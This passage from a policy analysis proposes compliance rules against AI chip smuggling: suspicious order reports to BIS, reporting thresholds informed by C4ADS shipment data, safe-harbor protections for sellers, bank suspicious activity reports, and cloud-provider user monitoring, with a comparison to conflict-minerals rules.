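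Suspicious order reports would also suit the AI chip trade, because a buyer that fails one seller's checks can now try another. BIS should be able to handle the number of reports. Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 fiscal year was about $216 billion, equal to 21,600 orders of $10 million each. Resales would add to this, but even if sellers reported a tenth of all large orders, BIS would receive only thousands of reports a year.

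The threshold would have to be set carefully. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000, which is less than the price of one eight-chip server. A $10 million threshold would miss a shipment of that size. It would catch the multi-billion-dollar buyers, which matter more for training large models, and the rules could still require sellers to report smaller orders that raised a serious red flag.

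Sellers would need different legal protection from banks. A seller needs protection against claims by its customer, but it also worries that its own report will prove that it knew of a problem. One solution would be for the seller to hold the order while BIS had, say, ten working days to respond. If BIS raised no objection and the seller had told it everything, BIS could not later use the report as evidence against the seller. Sellers would then have a reason to report early, and BIS would have to respond to reports on time.

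Banks can supply information that sellers lack. A server maker sees who pays its invoice but not who paid its customer. Morrison Foerster reports that one smuggling defendant received more than $50 million in wire transfers originating in China, and that ALX Solutions, the small California exporter, was formed 20 days after the chip controls began. A bank could have noticed either fact. BIS and FinCEN have encouraged banks to file suspicious activity reports on evasion of export controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations*. In 2023 FinCEN said it had found 333 reports, covering nearly $1 billion, about suspected evasion of the controls on Russia.

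Continuous monitoring is least suited to the companies that sell chips, because only the cloud company knows who is logged in. Cloud companies should therefore be required to monitor users, as Egan and Heim proposed, while sellers should still be responsible for checking that the cloud company is real and received the machines.

The minerals rules are a less useful model than the bank rules. Smelter audits trace a finished product back to the source of its ore, whereas chips are diverted after they have passed the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies. Audits of Nvidia and the main server makers could still give inspectors a reliable list of which serial numbers went to which first buyer.

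Public reporting would also be useful if it covered results. Sellers could publish how many customers they inspected and how many servers they could not find, without naming the customers. But public shame works on phone makers because they have brands to protect, and it would not work on a shell company in Johor. The minerals rules also let a company keep buying after it investigates and reports that it could not determine the minerals' origin. For AI chips, a seller that cannot establish where a customer's last delivery went should have to hold the next one.
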